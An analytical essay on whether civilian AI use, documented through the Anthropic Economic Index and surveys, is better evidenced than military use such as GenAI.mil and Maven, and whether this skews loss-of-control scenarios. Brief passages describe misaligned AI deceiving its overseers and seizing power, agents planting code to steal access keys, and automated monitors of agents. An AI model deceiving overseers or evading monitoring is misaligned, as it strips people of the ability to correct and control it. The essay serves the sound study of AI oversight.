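# Unequal evidence on civilian and military AI use, and whether it skews loss-of-control scenarios

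## The question and the terms it needs

Civilian use of artificial intelligence (AI) is better documented in public than military use. Companies that sell AI systems log civilian use automatically and publish analyses of the logs, and survey researchers ask firms and households what they use. The most consequential military use becomes public mainly through leaks, anonymous sources and official claims. A growing literature tries to describe how people might lose control of AI. If its writers rely on whatever is easiest to document, they may favour accounts in which civilians hand decisions over to AI.

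The evidence on Claude, an AI model developed by Anthropic, is more detailed for civilian use than for military use. Anthropic (2026) sampled 1 million conversations from its consumer website and developer interface for the week of 5 to 12 February, and published what people had used Claude for, including the average wage that such work earns in the United States. *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (Axios, 2026) reported on 13 February that the US military had used Claude in the operation to capture Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela. Axios relied on two unnamed sources and could not confirm what Claude had done. Anthropic's spokesperson would not say whether the military had used Claude in that operation or any other.

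### Loss of control

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems that matter to them. Many writers use the phrase more narrowly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by a large group of experts, uses it for cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A footnote excludes "passive" loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that their own control weakens. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, adopts the same definition but counts over-dependence on AI as a form of loss of control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, leave human disempowerment out of their taxonomy because they find it too uncertain for their method. A writer's choice of definition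 can therefore determine whether civilian delegation is included before the writer considers any evidence about deployment.

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that even people who write about the subject at length seldom define control. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control without any AI system gaining it, and they can lose it to systems far below superintelligence. This broad definition is useful for comparing civilian and military settings because a narrower one might exclude one of them.

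"Loss of control" also has older uses in defence. Stix and colleagues found official documents that use it for an adversary seizing a nuclear or autonomous weapon, for stolen information, for mishaps in air combat and for interference with command. Searching military papers for the phrase will therefore return many results unrelated to AI.

### Two kinds of scenario

In a civilian-delegation scenario, people lose control because firms, public offices and individuals hand more and more decisions to AI. For example, a retailer lets an AI system choose its suppliers, then set wages, then plan investments, because rivals that still wait for human approval are losing money. Some years later, the tax office, the banks and most other employers have done the same, and none of their remaining staff understand the work well enough to take it back.

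The model for such accounts is *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, which describes a process that doesn't require any AI system to plot anything. They observe that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Competition then pushes each institution to replace people with AI, and those that resist fall behind. Once an institution can run without people, it has less reason to serve them. The damage spreads because companies that have grown rich on AI can use the money to shape law and public opinion.

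In a military scenario, people lose control through AI used in weapons, targeting, command, intelligence or cyber operations. For example, two rival states might let AI systems run their air defences and order retaliation because officers react too slowly. A faulty sensor reading sets off a strike, the other state's system retaliates, and the two countries are at war before a commander on either side has intervened.

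*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) calls this a "flash war", after the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading algorithms reacted to one another's trades and about a trillion dollars of share value vanished within minutes. The stock market recovered quickly, but recovery from a flash war might be much less complete. The paper describes a feedback loop in which AI speeds up combat, human judgement becomes the slow part, commanders hand over more decisions to AI to keep up, and combat speeds up again.

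The two types differ in the setting in which people hand over decisions, not in speed. The Flash Crash was sudden and civilian, and control over an army could be lost slowly. Kulveit and colleagues themselves discuss automating police, intelligence services and armed forces, which would remove soldiers who can refuse an order. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) applies their idea of gradual disempowerment to military systems and warns that small decreases in human control may go unnoticed until the authority has gone. Gruetzemacher lists both gradual disempowerment and systems that interact too fast for people to oversee under "accidental" loss of control, and the second description would also fit a flash war.

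Many of the best-known scenarios belong to neither type. In these, a misaligned system, one whose goals conflict with what its developers or users intend, deceives the people in charge and seizes power. In January 2025, Kulveit and colleagues presented gradual disempowerment as an alternative to that story and to stories of deliberate misuse. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, still describes them as a new class. This complicates the suspicion of bias a little, because someone who writes about civilian delegation may have been reacting against stories of sudden takeover, without considering whether civilian or military use is better documented.

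### The streetlight effect and its neighbours

The streetlight effect is the tendency to search where evidence is easy to get instead of where the answer is likely to be. The name comes from a joke in which a policeman helps a drunk man look for his keys under a streetlight. When the policeman asks whether he is sure he dropped them there, the man says he lost them in the park but is searching under the streetlight because he can see there.

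Looking under the lamp can be reasonable, because light makes searching easier. Noam Chomsky has compared science to the drunk on the ground that it has no other choice. But the man would be wrong to decide, after an hour under the lamp, that the park must be empty. Likewise, a researcher can reasonably study chatbot logs because no army publishes its own, but she would be wrong to rank civilian delegation as the likelier way to lose control just because most of her notes are about it.

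Three other biases are easily confused with this one. The first is the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. It works through memory, so it can mislead even someone with perfect data. Here it might well push the other way, toward military uses, because a raid that captures a head of state is easier to remember than a table of office tasks.

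Selection bias arises when the cases in a dataset differ systematically from the cases left out. A survey that skipped every soldier would have this bias if its makers claimed that it described the whole workforce. A proper random sample of civilian users describes those users without selection bias, but using it to answer a question about armies would still be the streetlight error.

Publication bias affects studies that have already been done, as when researchers leave disappointing results unpublished, whereas under the streetlight effect the studies are never done. Both may affect the evidence on military AI. *AI tool Claude helped capture Venezuelan dictator Maduro in US military raid* cites an unnamed source who told Fox News that Anthropic has visibility into both classified and unclassified use of Claude. If this single claim is right, some of the missing record exists but its holders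 keep it closed, and more interest from researchers would not make it available.

### The suspicion as four claims

The suspicion that uneven evidence skews loss-of-control scenarios bundles together four claims:

1. Researchers can measure civilian AI use better than military AI use.
2. Writers of loss-of-control scenarios rely on evidence of deployment, that is, of where and how people actually use AI.
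3. These writers give well-documented settings more weight than the evidence warrants.
4. Their comparison of civilian with military routes to loss of control is therefore wrong.

Claim 1 can be true while the rest are false. A writer might reason from incentives alone, arguing that firms that automate will beat firms that don't, so people will end up ceding decisions. She would have written the same scenario without any usage logs, so their quality cannot have biased her. Another writer might rely on deployment evidence without overweighting it, by studying the logs closely and allowing for everything they leave out. A third might overrate the civilian evidence and still rank the two routes correctly, either because civilian delegation really is more likely or because a second error cancels the first.

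So proof that civilian records are better would establish only claim 1. The evidence for that claim is how much use the records cover, who compiled them, and whether an outsider can check them. Claim 2 is about how writers argue. Their citations are some evidence, but writers may cite deployment evidence without relying on it, so a stricter test is whether their argument would change without it.

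*Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) shows how easily the claims are confused. It argues that AI safety researchers and military AI ethicists have both underestimated the catastrophic risk from AI agents built for military cyber operations. This supports claim 3 less than it seems to, because the paper criticizes the safety researchers for vague accounts of loss of control that lack an evidence-based model, and people who use little evidence can hardly have relied too heavily on the well-documented kind. The paper was also written to raise the alarm about a military threat, so its judgment that others neglect the threat needs independent support.

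Claim 3 requires some standard for how much weight a piece of evidence deserves. Experiments can supply one if they vary how well documented an option is and hold everything else fixed. How writers handle thin evidence is also informative. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), a study of wars other than those between great powers, describes the mechanisms that connect such wars to loss of control as "less grounded in evidence" than those for great-power escalation or catastrophic terrorism. It sets them out anyway because loss of control could do so much harm. The paper is an example of writers looking beyond the best-documented scenarios, but one paper proves little about a whole field.

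Claim 4 is the hardest to test because it requires estimating the real danger in both settings, including whatever never becomes public. The estimate depends on detection probability, the chance that a real case of use or failure becomes publicly known, which nobody can estimate from the known cases alone.

### Three quantities inside "adoption"

Good records can still mislead if readers take them for a measure of something else. The word "adoption" makes this mistake easy, because people use it loosely to mean how many people use AI, how much authority they give it, or how bad a failure would be.

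Published adoption rates measure how many people use AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts them above 50% in the United Arab Emirates and Singapore and below 10% in many lower-income economies. A country's rate could rise from below 10% to above 50% even if every new user checked each sentence the system produced.

Authority is what a system may decide or do without a person's approval. The January 2026 edition of Anthropic's Economic Index treats the autonomy users give Claude as a separate dimension. In the March edition, that autonomy had risen while the average wage attached to the tasks had fallen. Wages are a poor proxy for danger, but the figures suggest that people can hand over more authority even as the work becomes more trivial.

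The severity of a possible failure is separate from both how widely AI is used and how much authority it has. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* describes a case that illustrates the difference. On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet Air Defence Forces, was on duty when the early-warning system indicated that the United States had launched nuclear missiles. Protocol required him to treat the warning as a real attack, but he correctly judged it a false alarm. If an AI system took over Petrov's role, with the power to pass the warning on, the number of people using the technology would hardly change, but its authority would increase enormously. The possible harm would still be nuclear war, but there would no longer be a human check on the warning.

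Researchers who study where loss of control might start pay most attention to authority and harm, and none of the three sources discussed here lists the number of users as a factor. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* highlights three features of the setting where a system is deployed: its criticality (how important the affected processes are), the access it gives the system to resources and channels, and the permissions it gives the system to act. Stix and colleagues use three similar features and name the military, critical national infrastructure and AI research as high-stakes contexts. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* splits the danger into the probability that someone deploys a misaligned system and the expected harm if they do. It hypothesizes that war makes deployment more likely, gives such systems riskier powers and makes their failures harder to detect.

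The breadth of AI use does matter for civilian delegation, though, because that scenario depends on very many institutions handing over decisions at once. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to track the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and the scale of unsupervised AI spending, which would show both how widely AI is used and how much authority it has. Usage figures alone are partial evidence, so a writer assessing civilian delegation has some reason to consult them. A military loss of control could begin with one system and a few dozen operators, so even if an army published a complete count of its AI users, the count would give little idea of how near such a loss was.

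## Measuring civilian use: usage logs and surveys

The most detailed public record of civilian AI use is the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports that Anthropic compiles from its own usage logs. Usage logs, also called telemetry, are records that a system makes automatically and its provider can analyse. They capture what people do with Claude, including uses they would forget or leave out of a survey answer. But the logs are text, so the meaning of the published percentages depends on how Anthropic converts that text into numbers.

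### From a conversation to a percentage

Suppose the manager of a small warehouse pastes a faulty stock-control script into Claude's website and asks Claude to fix it. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) explain how Anthropic would include that conversation in its statistics.

For the January 2026 edition, Anthropic first drew random samples of 1 million conversations from the Free, Pro and Max plans of its website, Claude.ai, and 1 million records from its application programming interface (API), which developers use to build Claude into their own software. Both samples come from 13 to 20 November 2025. The website sample counts conversations rather than people, so a manager who opens forty conversations a week is about forty times as likely to appear as one who opens a single conversation. An API record holds only one prompt and one response,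 sometimes from the middle of a long job, because the data don't link a request to earlier ones.

Claude, rather than Anthropic's staff, reads an anonymised transcript of the manager's conversation and answers set questions about it, such as whether the purpose was work, coursework or personal, and whether the task succeeded. The researchers checked Claude's answers against a human's on a small set of conversations that users had submitted as feedback, which gave Anthropic permission to look at them. For the API, they used internal and synthetic examples. They acknowledge that neither set fully represents real traffic, and they claim only that the measures are "directionally accurate", meaning a task that scores higher for difficulty is probably harder, but the score itself may be off. They also used a newer Claude model as the classifier for this edition than for the previous one. Earlier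 switches had made modest differences, so a shift of a point or two between editions may come from the classifier rather than from users.

Claude then matches the conversation to an entry in O*NET, a US government database that breaks occupations down into tasks. The manager's request would probably count as modifying software to correct errors, the most common task in the sample, at 6% of website conversations and a tenth of API records. Because the match is based on the task rather than the user's job, the warehouse manager's conversation adds to the third of website use that falls under computing and mathematics. O*NET lists military-specific occupations by title without describing their tasks, so a request about artillery would be matched to a civilian occupation or to none.

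The next ratings concern how the manager worked with Claude. The conversation counts as automation if she handed over the script and took back the corrected version with little discussion. It counts as augmentation if she worked through the problem with Claude in several rounds, asked it to explain the error, or wanted comments on her own correction. Claude separately rates autonomy, meaning how much the user left it to decide, on a scale from 1 to 5. Appel and colleagues illustrate the difference between automation and autonomy with a request to translate a paragraph into French, which is highly automated but leaves Claude very little to decide.

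To protect privacy, Anthropic drops any category with fewer than 15 conversations or 5 accounts. For the finer groupings that Claude builds from the requests, the minimum is 500 conversations and 250 accounts. These thresholds could hide early signs of lost control. If thirty engineers at a power company began letting Claude plan how to reroute electricity, their work would be counted only within a broader category, however much depended on it.

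### What the logs have found

Appel and colleagues classed 52% of website conversations as augmentation, 45% as automation and 3% as neither. Augmentation had led by 56% to 41% in January 2025, but automation had overtaken it by August, and augmentation was ahead again by November. A writer who had seen only the August figures could have reported a rapid move towards full delegation. The researchers say the August figures overstated the pace, though they still think the underlying trend is towards automation.

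About three-quarters of API records were automation, but the average autonomy rating, which measures how much Claude is left to decide, was lower on the API than the website's 3.4 out of 5. This may be because a company can automate a whole job and still leave Claude little to decide. In one common API use, for example, Claude sorts a company's email into categories the company has already chosen.

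Comparisons between countries show even more clearly that heavier use doesn't imply more delegated authority. In countries with more Claude use per working-age person, people tend to give it less autonomy in each conversation. Appel and colleagues warn against inferring causes from such correlations, and the relationship doesn't hold among US states. Still, a ranking of countries by how much they use Claude would be partly backwards as a ranking of how much they delegate to it.

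In the March edition, which uses the February 2026 sample, Anthropic found that augmentation had risen slightly on the website and that automation had fallen sharply on the API. The fall in automation may reflect a change in the mix of products rather than in how much work businesses delegate. The API sample now contained a lot of traffic from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which splits a job into many small requests that the classifier labels as separate tasks. Over the same three months, the share of API traffic for automated trading and market monitoring at least doubled, as did the share for automated sales work.

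The June edition replaced week-long samples with continuous sampling and compared autonomy across products. Anthropic found that people gave Claude more autonomy in Claude Code than in ordinary chat and Cowork, its agent for general office work, by 0.37 points on the scale from 1 to 5. About two-thirds of that gap came from people delegating more of the work on the same kinds of task. For example, the median conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds in chat and Cowork, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt. More capable models explain only part of the gap, which was still 0.26 points when both sides of the comparison used Sonnet, a mid-range Anthropic model. So a company can change how much people delegate by changing the product around a model, and a forecast based only on what models can do would miss this.

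The June results also show a weakness in the autonomy scale, which rates how much discretion Claude has within a task but not the consequences of a mistake. Websites, games and presentations score high because they leave many choices open, while calculations score low because they leave few. By this measure, someone who asks for a computer game gives Claude more autonomy than a nurse who asks it to calculate a dose, although a mistake in the dose could kill a patient. Anthropic's web page for the Index lists its last update as 26 June 2026, so the June edition appears to be the latest.

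OpenAI has published a comparable study of ChatGPT, the most widely used chatbot. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that about 10% of the world's adults were using it by July 2025. They too used automated classifiers so that no researcher read the messages, and they covered only consumer plans. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% in a year. About half of all messages asked for information or advice, and 40% asked ChatGPT to produce something, such as an email or code. These figures show that hundreds of millions of people consult an AI system, but they are little evidence of how much authority people give it, because a person who asks for a draft email usually still decides whether to send it.

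### Agents and the people supervising them

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) comes closer to measuring authority because it covers what AI systems do as well as what people ask for. It defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. The researchers drew 998,481 tool calls (individual uses of a tool) at random from the API. They had Claude rate each one from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and judge whether a person seemed to be involved.

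According to these ratings, 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as emailing a customer, but that is still about 8,000 actions in the sample.

The 73% figure for human involvement is probably too high. When the researchers checked by hand, Claude was nearly always right in judging that nobody was involved, but it sometimes found human involvement where there was none. The figure could also miss some human involvement, because a customer may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones. The average hides this difference, and the complex tasks are the ones that someone worried about loss of control would most want to examine.

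Anthropic also struggles to tell real actions from tests. The riskiest group of tool calls, which involved planting hidden code to steal access keys, averaged 6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy. The researchers believe many of these calls were security evaluations, and they don't know whether the financial trades Claude ordered went through. Usage logs are therefore a poor source on actual failures, and most of what the public knows about them comes from separate incident disclosures.

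For Claude Code, Anthropic can follow whole sessions, so the same study could measure how long the agent works before it stops. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. Both figures are accurate, but a writer could cite the median to show that people supervise AI closely or the 99.9th percentile to show that they are giving it more autonomy.

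People also supervised differently as they gained experience. New users let Claude Code run without approving each action in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee Claude Code, but have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

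That is a reasonable reading of the numbers for programmers, who can run the code and see whether it works. It might not carry over to law or medicine, where checking an answer can take as much expertise as producing it, as Anthropic itself points out. The conclusion also suits the company, which argues in the same study against rules requiring people to approve every action. Outsiders can't inspect the transcripts to see whether the interruptions came at the right moments.

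Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) directly examines who makes the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by roughly 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. It separated planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, from execution decisions, such as which files to change. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

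Of the log-based measures, this one comes closest to capturing the kind of delegation that matters for loss of control. In these sessions, the people who understood the task best delegated the most per instruction, which conflicts with the part of the civilian-delegation scenario where people hand over work they no longer understand. A typical prompt from an expert led Claude to take 12 actions, compared with about five for a novice's prompt. Expert sessions also succeeded more often.

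This is little reassurance, for two reasons. First, the 70% figure gives every decision equal weight, so a user could make most of the plans and still leave to Claude the one choice that later brings down a payment system. Second, the figure covers only sessions in which a person took part. Anthropic left out non-interactive use, in which software runs Claude Code without a person in the conversation, although it describes such use as a substantial share of activity.

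### One company's measurements of itself

Gradual disempowerment happens within institutions, so a sample of sessions from thousands of unrelated users can't show how far it has gone in any one of them. Anthropic's records of its own staff come closer to showing this. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the company's R&D Automation Index, which rates Anthropic's AI research on a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without any human involvement. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, but none had reached AL5.

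An earlier Anthropic survey measured how often the company's engineers and researchers used Claude. They said they used it in 60% of their work, and that 27% of the work they did with it would not have been done otherwise, such as building small tools that nobody would have had time to make. The two sources differ in date and method, so the gap between their percentages is not meaningful, but an organisation can evidently use AI in most of its work well before it lets AI lead much of it.

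A better clue about control in the same records is how much of the agents' work people can still follow. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, calculate that by August agents working interactively with employees worked six hours for every hour the employees did. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Wilmers and colleagues call human attention the bottleneck. Staff have responded by building tools to keep track of agents. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that setting up, directing and supervising AI grew from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% the following spring.

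However, an hour of agent time may contain little work. Business Today also reports that agents spend around 80% of a session waiting for human input, so a ratio of six to one is weak evidence that machines do six times as much work as people. The waiting also suggests that employees still hold agents back at many points. Competition would push companies to reduce it, because they could get much more out of agents that didn't have to wait.

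Some of the supervision is automated. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's busiest internal platform in August. An automatic monitor checked every action before it went ahead and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, which sent about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, to people. The low blocking rate could mean that the agents behaved well or that the monitor missed problems.

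Wilmers and colleagues suggest that Anthropic could be a leading indicator for other employers. It could also be a poor guide, because its staff build the system they delegate to, and few hospitals or tax offices could write their own monitoring tools. The study also still relies on a company for evidence about its own product, since Anthropic supplied both the data and the analysis.

### Surveys of firms and workers

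Surveys can reach people whom a provider's logs miss, including those who use a rival's product or no AI at all. But the results depend heavily on how the question is worded. In its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which regularly covers a large sample of businesses, the US Census Bureau asked for two years whether a business had used AI in producing goods or services. In late 2025 it broadened the question to use in any business function, and the measured share of businesses using AI rose from about 10% to about 18%.

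A bakery whose bookkeeper used a chatbot to write to suppliers could truthfully have answered no to the old question, because nobody used AI to make bread, but yes to the new one. Some of the eight-point jump may be real growth, but most of it came too fast for that. A reader who joined the two series would conclude that AI use had nearly doubled in a few months. The new wording is probably better for an economist who wants to know how widely AI has spread, but it is no better for someone studying control, because the bakery and a bank that lets an AI system approve loans would both answer yes.

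The consulting firm McKinsey asks specifically about AI agents. In its global survey of mid-2025, 23% of respondents said their organisations were scaling an agent somewhere in the business, and another 39% said they were experimenting. This question is closer to measuring delegation than the Census question, since agents take actions. But "scaling" means only that a company is extending its use of agents, and a person may still sign off every action. The 23% is also not directly comparable with the Census Bureau's 18% for AI in general, because the Census Bureau samples American employers, most of them small, whereas McKinsey questions people at organisations around the world, including many large companies.

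Anthropic launched its own survey in April 2026 and linked about 9,700 respondents' answers to their usage logs, using a method meant to protect privacy. Unusually, the linked data allow researchers to compare what people say about AI with how they use it. More than a third of respondents expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year. Those who used Claude in the most automated way were also the most optimistic about their pay and job security.

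Heavy delegators in the survey reported learning from AI about as often as everyone else. This bears on whether people could take work back after handing it over, because a common worry is that those who delegate whole tasks stop learning and eventually can't do the work themselves. Anthropic rightly notes that self-assessments can't rule out that skills are eroding. A better test would give people their old tasks without AI and measure how well they did.

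The respondents were also far from typical. About 30% worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4% of American employees, and only 12% were women. Anthropic excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions in the period it examined. The survey therefore describes keen users and provides little evidence of how society at large feels about delegating to AI.

### What the civilian records leave out

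The sampling frames of the main American surveys, meaning the lists of people or organisations they draw from, leave out the armed forces. The Census Bureau's survey covers businesses, so it excludes army units. A company that makes targeting software could be included, but it would give a yes-or-no answer like any other business. The Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the US unemployment rate, excludes people on active duty from its labour statistics, so questions about AI added to it cover only civilian workers. Counts of military users, such as those for the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform, come from the military itself.

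Anthropic's logs also omit some uses of Claude. According to a footnote, the March edition samples only traffic that goes directly through Anthropic, not use through Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud Vertex. Large or security-conscious organisations have good reasons to prefer these cloud services, which let them run Claude alongside their other systems. The January sample also drew its conversations from three plans for individuals, so it excludes those on the plans Anthropic sells to companies and other organisations.

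Anthropic does not list its special government versions of Claude among the products that supply data for the Index. Some officials may still appear in the sample, since a civil servant with a personal account would look like any other user. But the Index can't be used to estimate government use, and if the US military did use Claude in the Maduro operation, as Axios reported, readers couldn't learn that from the Index. Openly available models leave an even larger gap. Anyone can download one and run it on their own computers, so no company holds a central log of how it is used.

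Researchers also have an incomplete view of civilian AI use. A bank that runs an open model on its own servers may be as invisible to them as an intelligence agency, at least until a regulator asks. Some civilian data are also missing for reasons connected with delegation itself. Statisticians call data "missing not at random" when their absence depends on what is being measured. Anthropic can follow full sessions when a person uses Claude Code interactively, but it can't link API requests into sessions, and it left non-interactive use out of its study of decisions. In both API traffic and non-interactive use, Claude is likely to be getting its instructions from software rather than a person.

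Removing potentially dangerous material has a similar effect. Appel and colleagues excluded website conversations flagged for possible safety violations before their analysis. That makes sense in a study of the economy, where abuse would distort the figures, but it also means that Anthropic has already removed some of the most likely examples from the data before a writer searches the Index for signs of trouble.

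### Delegation or only frequency?

Most of these sources measure how often people use AI, and the ChatGPT study and the Census survey measure little else. The Economic Index also measures automation and autonomy, but automation can include translating a paragraph, and autonomy can include deciding how to design a game. Neither measure shows whether an AI system controlled anything important.

Three of Anthropic's studies measure delegation to some extent. The agent study covers human involvement and whether actions can be undone, the study of coding sessions covers who makes the decisions, and the R&D Automation Index covers the share of one institution's work that AI leads. All three come from one company and mostly concern software or AI research. None of these sources has comparable data on courts, banks, hospitals or ministries, which matter just as much in the civilian-delegation scenario.

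Kulveit and colleagues call for tracking the share of corporate decisions that AI makes. The nearest figure in the logs is Claude's share of decisions in coding sessions, which may give choosing a file name as much weight as choosing a supplier. On unsupervised spending, Anthropic's agent study found AI systems ordering trades but did not determine how much money was at stake.

Even perfect data on single actions would leave out the hardest part of the scenario, which is whether an organization can still manage without its AI system. Suppose a supermarket chain lets an AI system place all its orders, and every order can be cancelled within a day. In the agent study's terms, each action is reversible. But if the chain has dismissed its buyers and lost touch with its suppliers, it can't go back to ordering by hand, and its managers have lost control of purchasing even though they can cancel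 any order. To detect that, a researcher would need to know whether the chain could still stock its shelves with the system switched off for a month. A usage log can't show this because it records only what happens while the system is on. Researchers could learn it from a survey only by asking firms that had tried switching their systems off.

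## Military use: official figures, contracts and public documents

Most public numbers on military AI use come from military officials. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has released a series of figures for GenAI.mil, a website that gives its service members, civilian employees and contractors access to commercial chatbots. GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini. According to Fortune (2026), the department announced at the end of August 2026 that it was adding ChatGPT and Grok.

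Officials have put the number of users, in a workforce of about 3 million, at 80,000 in December 2025, 1.1 million in February 2026, 1.5 million in June, 1.7 million in July and over 2 million in a single week in September. They were not always counting the same thing, so the figures are not a reliable measure of growth.

### What the GenAI.mil figures count

The 80,000 people reported as GenAI.mil's first users were probably not using GenAI.mil. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward* (Harper, 2026) quotes James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, as saying that roughly 80,000 people were using generative AI when the second Trump administration took office, on models the department had built itself. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, gives the same number but dates it to May 2025 in *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as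 Battlefield Integration Accelerates* (Smith, 2026) and to December in DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*. *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) then reported it as GenAI.mil's own total at launch, so the new platform's growth was measured from a rough estimate for a set of older tools.

A Pentagon official quoted in DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil* gave the February figure, saying the platform had had 1.1 million "unique users" to date. Each person is counted once, so the total can only rise. A sergeant who asked Gemini one question in December and never went back would still be counted. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed practically all employees to use GenAI.mil, so many will have tried it because their superiors told them to. The 1.2 million "discrete users" that DefenseScoop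 (2026) reported in April seem to be the same kind of total.

In June, Michael told an audience in Washington that 1.5 million people were "using AI every day". Later that month, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office announced that over 1.6 million personnel "have used" GenAI.mil (CDAO, 2026). Michael was probably giving a total for everyone who had used any of the department's AI tools, and added "every day" loosely. He had already given 1.5 million as the department's whole AI user base in May, when CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) put GenAI.mil itself at 1.3 million. If his June figure were for GenAI.mil alone, more than nine in ten of the people who had ever tried it would have been using it daily. Constantin nonetheless reported 1.5 million daily users of GenAI.mil.

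The September figures are harder to reconcile. Mazol said on 22 September that 1.7 million people had used the platform. Two days later, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported the higher weekly figure from another senior official. A platform can't have more users in one week than it has ever had. Mazol's total may have been out of date, since Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, had reported the same 1.7 million in early July. The weekly figure may also count something broader than people, such as accounts.

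A change in the wording of the Census Bureau's survey questions caused a similar jump in civilian figures, but the Bureau publishes those questions, so readers can see what changed. For GenAI.mil, readers have to guess the unit from an official's remarks at a conference.

### Checking the claim of daily use

The Pentagon has also released totals for prompts, the requests people send to a chatbot, which allow a rough check. The June announcement from the Chief Digital and AI Office mentions "tens of millions of prompts" in the platform's first six months, which means fewer than 100 million. Divided among 1.6 million people, that is at most about 62 prompts each on average, or roughly one every two working days, and a single task can take several prompts. So either nearly everyone used GenAI.mil lightly, or a minority used it a lot and the rest hardly used it.

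The May total is more precise. In a post relayed by CDO Magazine, the Pentagon's research and engineering office reported more than 57 million prompts from 1.3 million users, or about 44 each. That averages about half a million prompts per working day since the launch, so at most about half a million people could have used the platform on an average working day, assuming each sent only one prompt.

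These totals don't quite disprove Michael's claim, because he was describing June and the averages include the platform's slow first weeks. Users could have sent up to 43 million prompts in the month or so between the two announcements, just enough for 1.5 million people to send a little over one each per working day. But daily traffic would have had to quadruple within weeks while the number of users grew by about a quarter. Mazol's September estimate, that about half a million people use generative AI "pretty much every day", is a third of Michael's figure and fits the totals much better. It is also more useful for judging how many people in the department have come to depend on these tools.

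Harper reports that staff had created 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil by April, but that count alone doesn't show that they were delegating work on a large scale. CDO Magazine's figures include 870,000 agent sessions by May, an average of fewer than nine per agent. The June announcement refers to hundreds of thousands of agents, which would make the average lower still. "Agent" could also cover anything from a chatbot with saved instructions to software that files forms by itself, and only the second would involve much delegation.

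### Maven and the targets in Iran

GenAI.mil is mainly an office tool. Michael said the department was talking about "the average employee" at this stage, not "the warfighters in Central Command", the headquarters that runs American operations in the Middle East. Among combat systems, the most prominent figures released by officials are for the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. Maven combines drone video, satellite images, intelligence reports and maps, and helps commanders find and strike targets faster.

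*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes Mazol as saying that Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. He linked the growth to Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran that began on 28 February. But he described commands rushing to "sign up", so some of these users may have an account but rarely use it. The Marine Corps has given a count of active users, which is a better measure of use. Terrill reports in *Military Times* that about 5,500 Marines used Maven in the month before an August training summit.

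A doubling of Maven's users also doesn't necessarily mean that AI use in combat has doubled. Terrill reports that the Marines now file their situation reports through a Maven application, which replaced a manual process. A new user might be choosing bombing targets or recording how many vehicles are under repair.

Officials have tied Maven more directly to combat by citing the number of targets struck. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to the Turkish magazine Ekonomist's *İran'dan BM'ye "Askeri yapay zeka" çağrısı*, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a court under oath in June that Maven, which was running xAI's Grok, had enabled strikes on 2,000 targets within 96 hours. In September he said that Maven had helped the military strike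 13,000 targets in 38 days.

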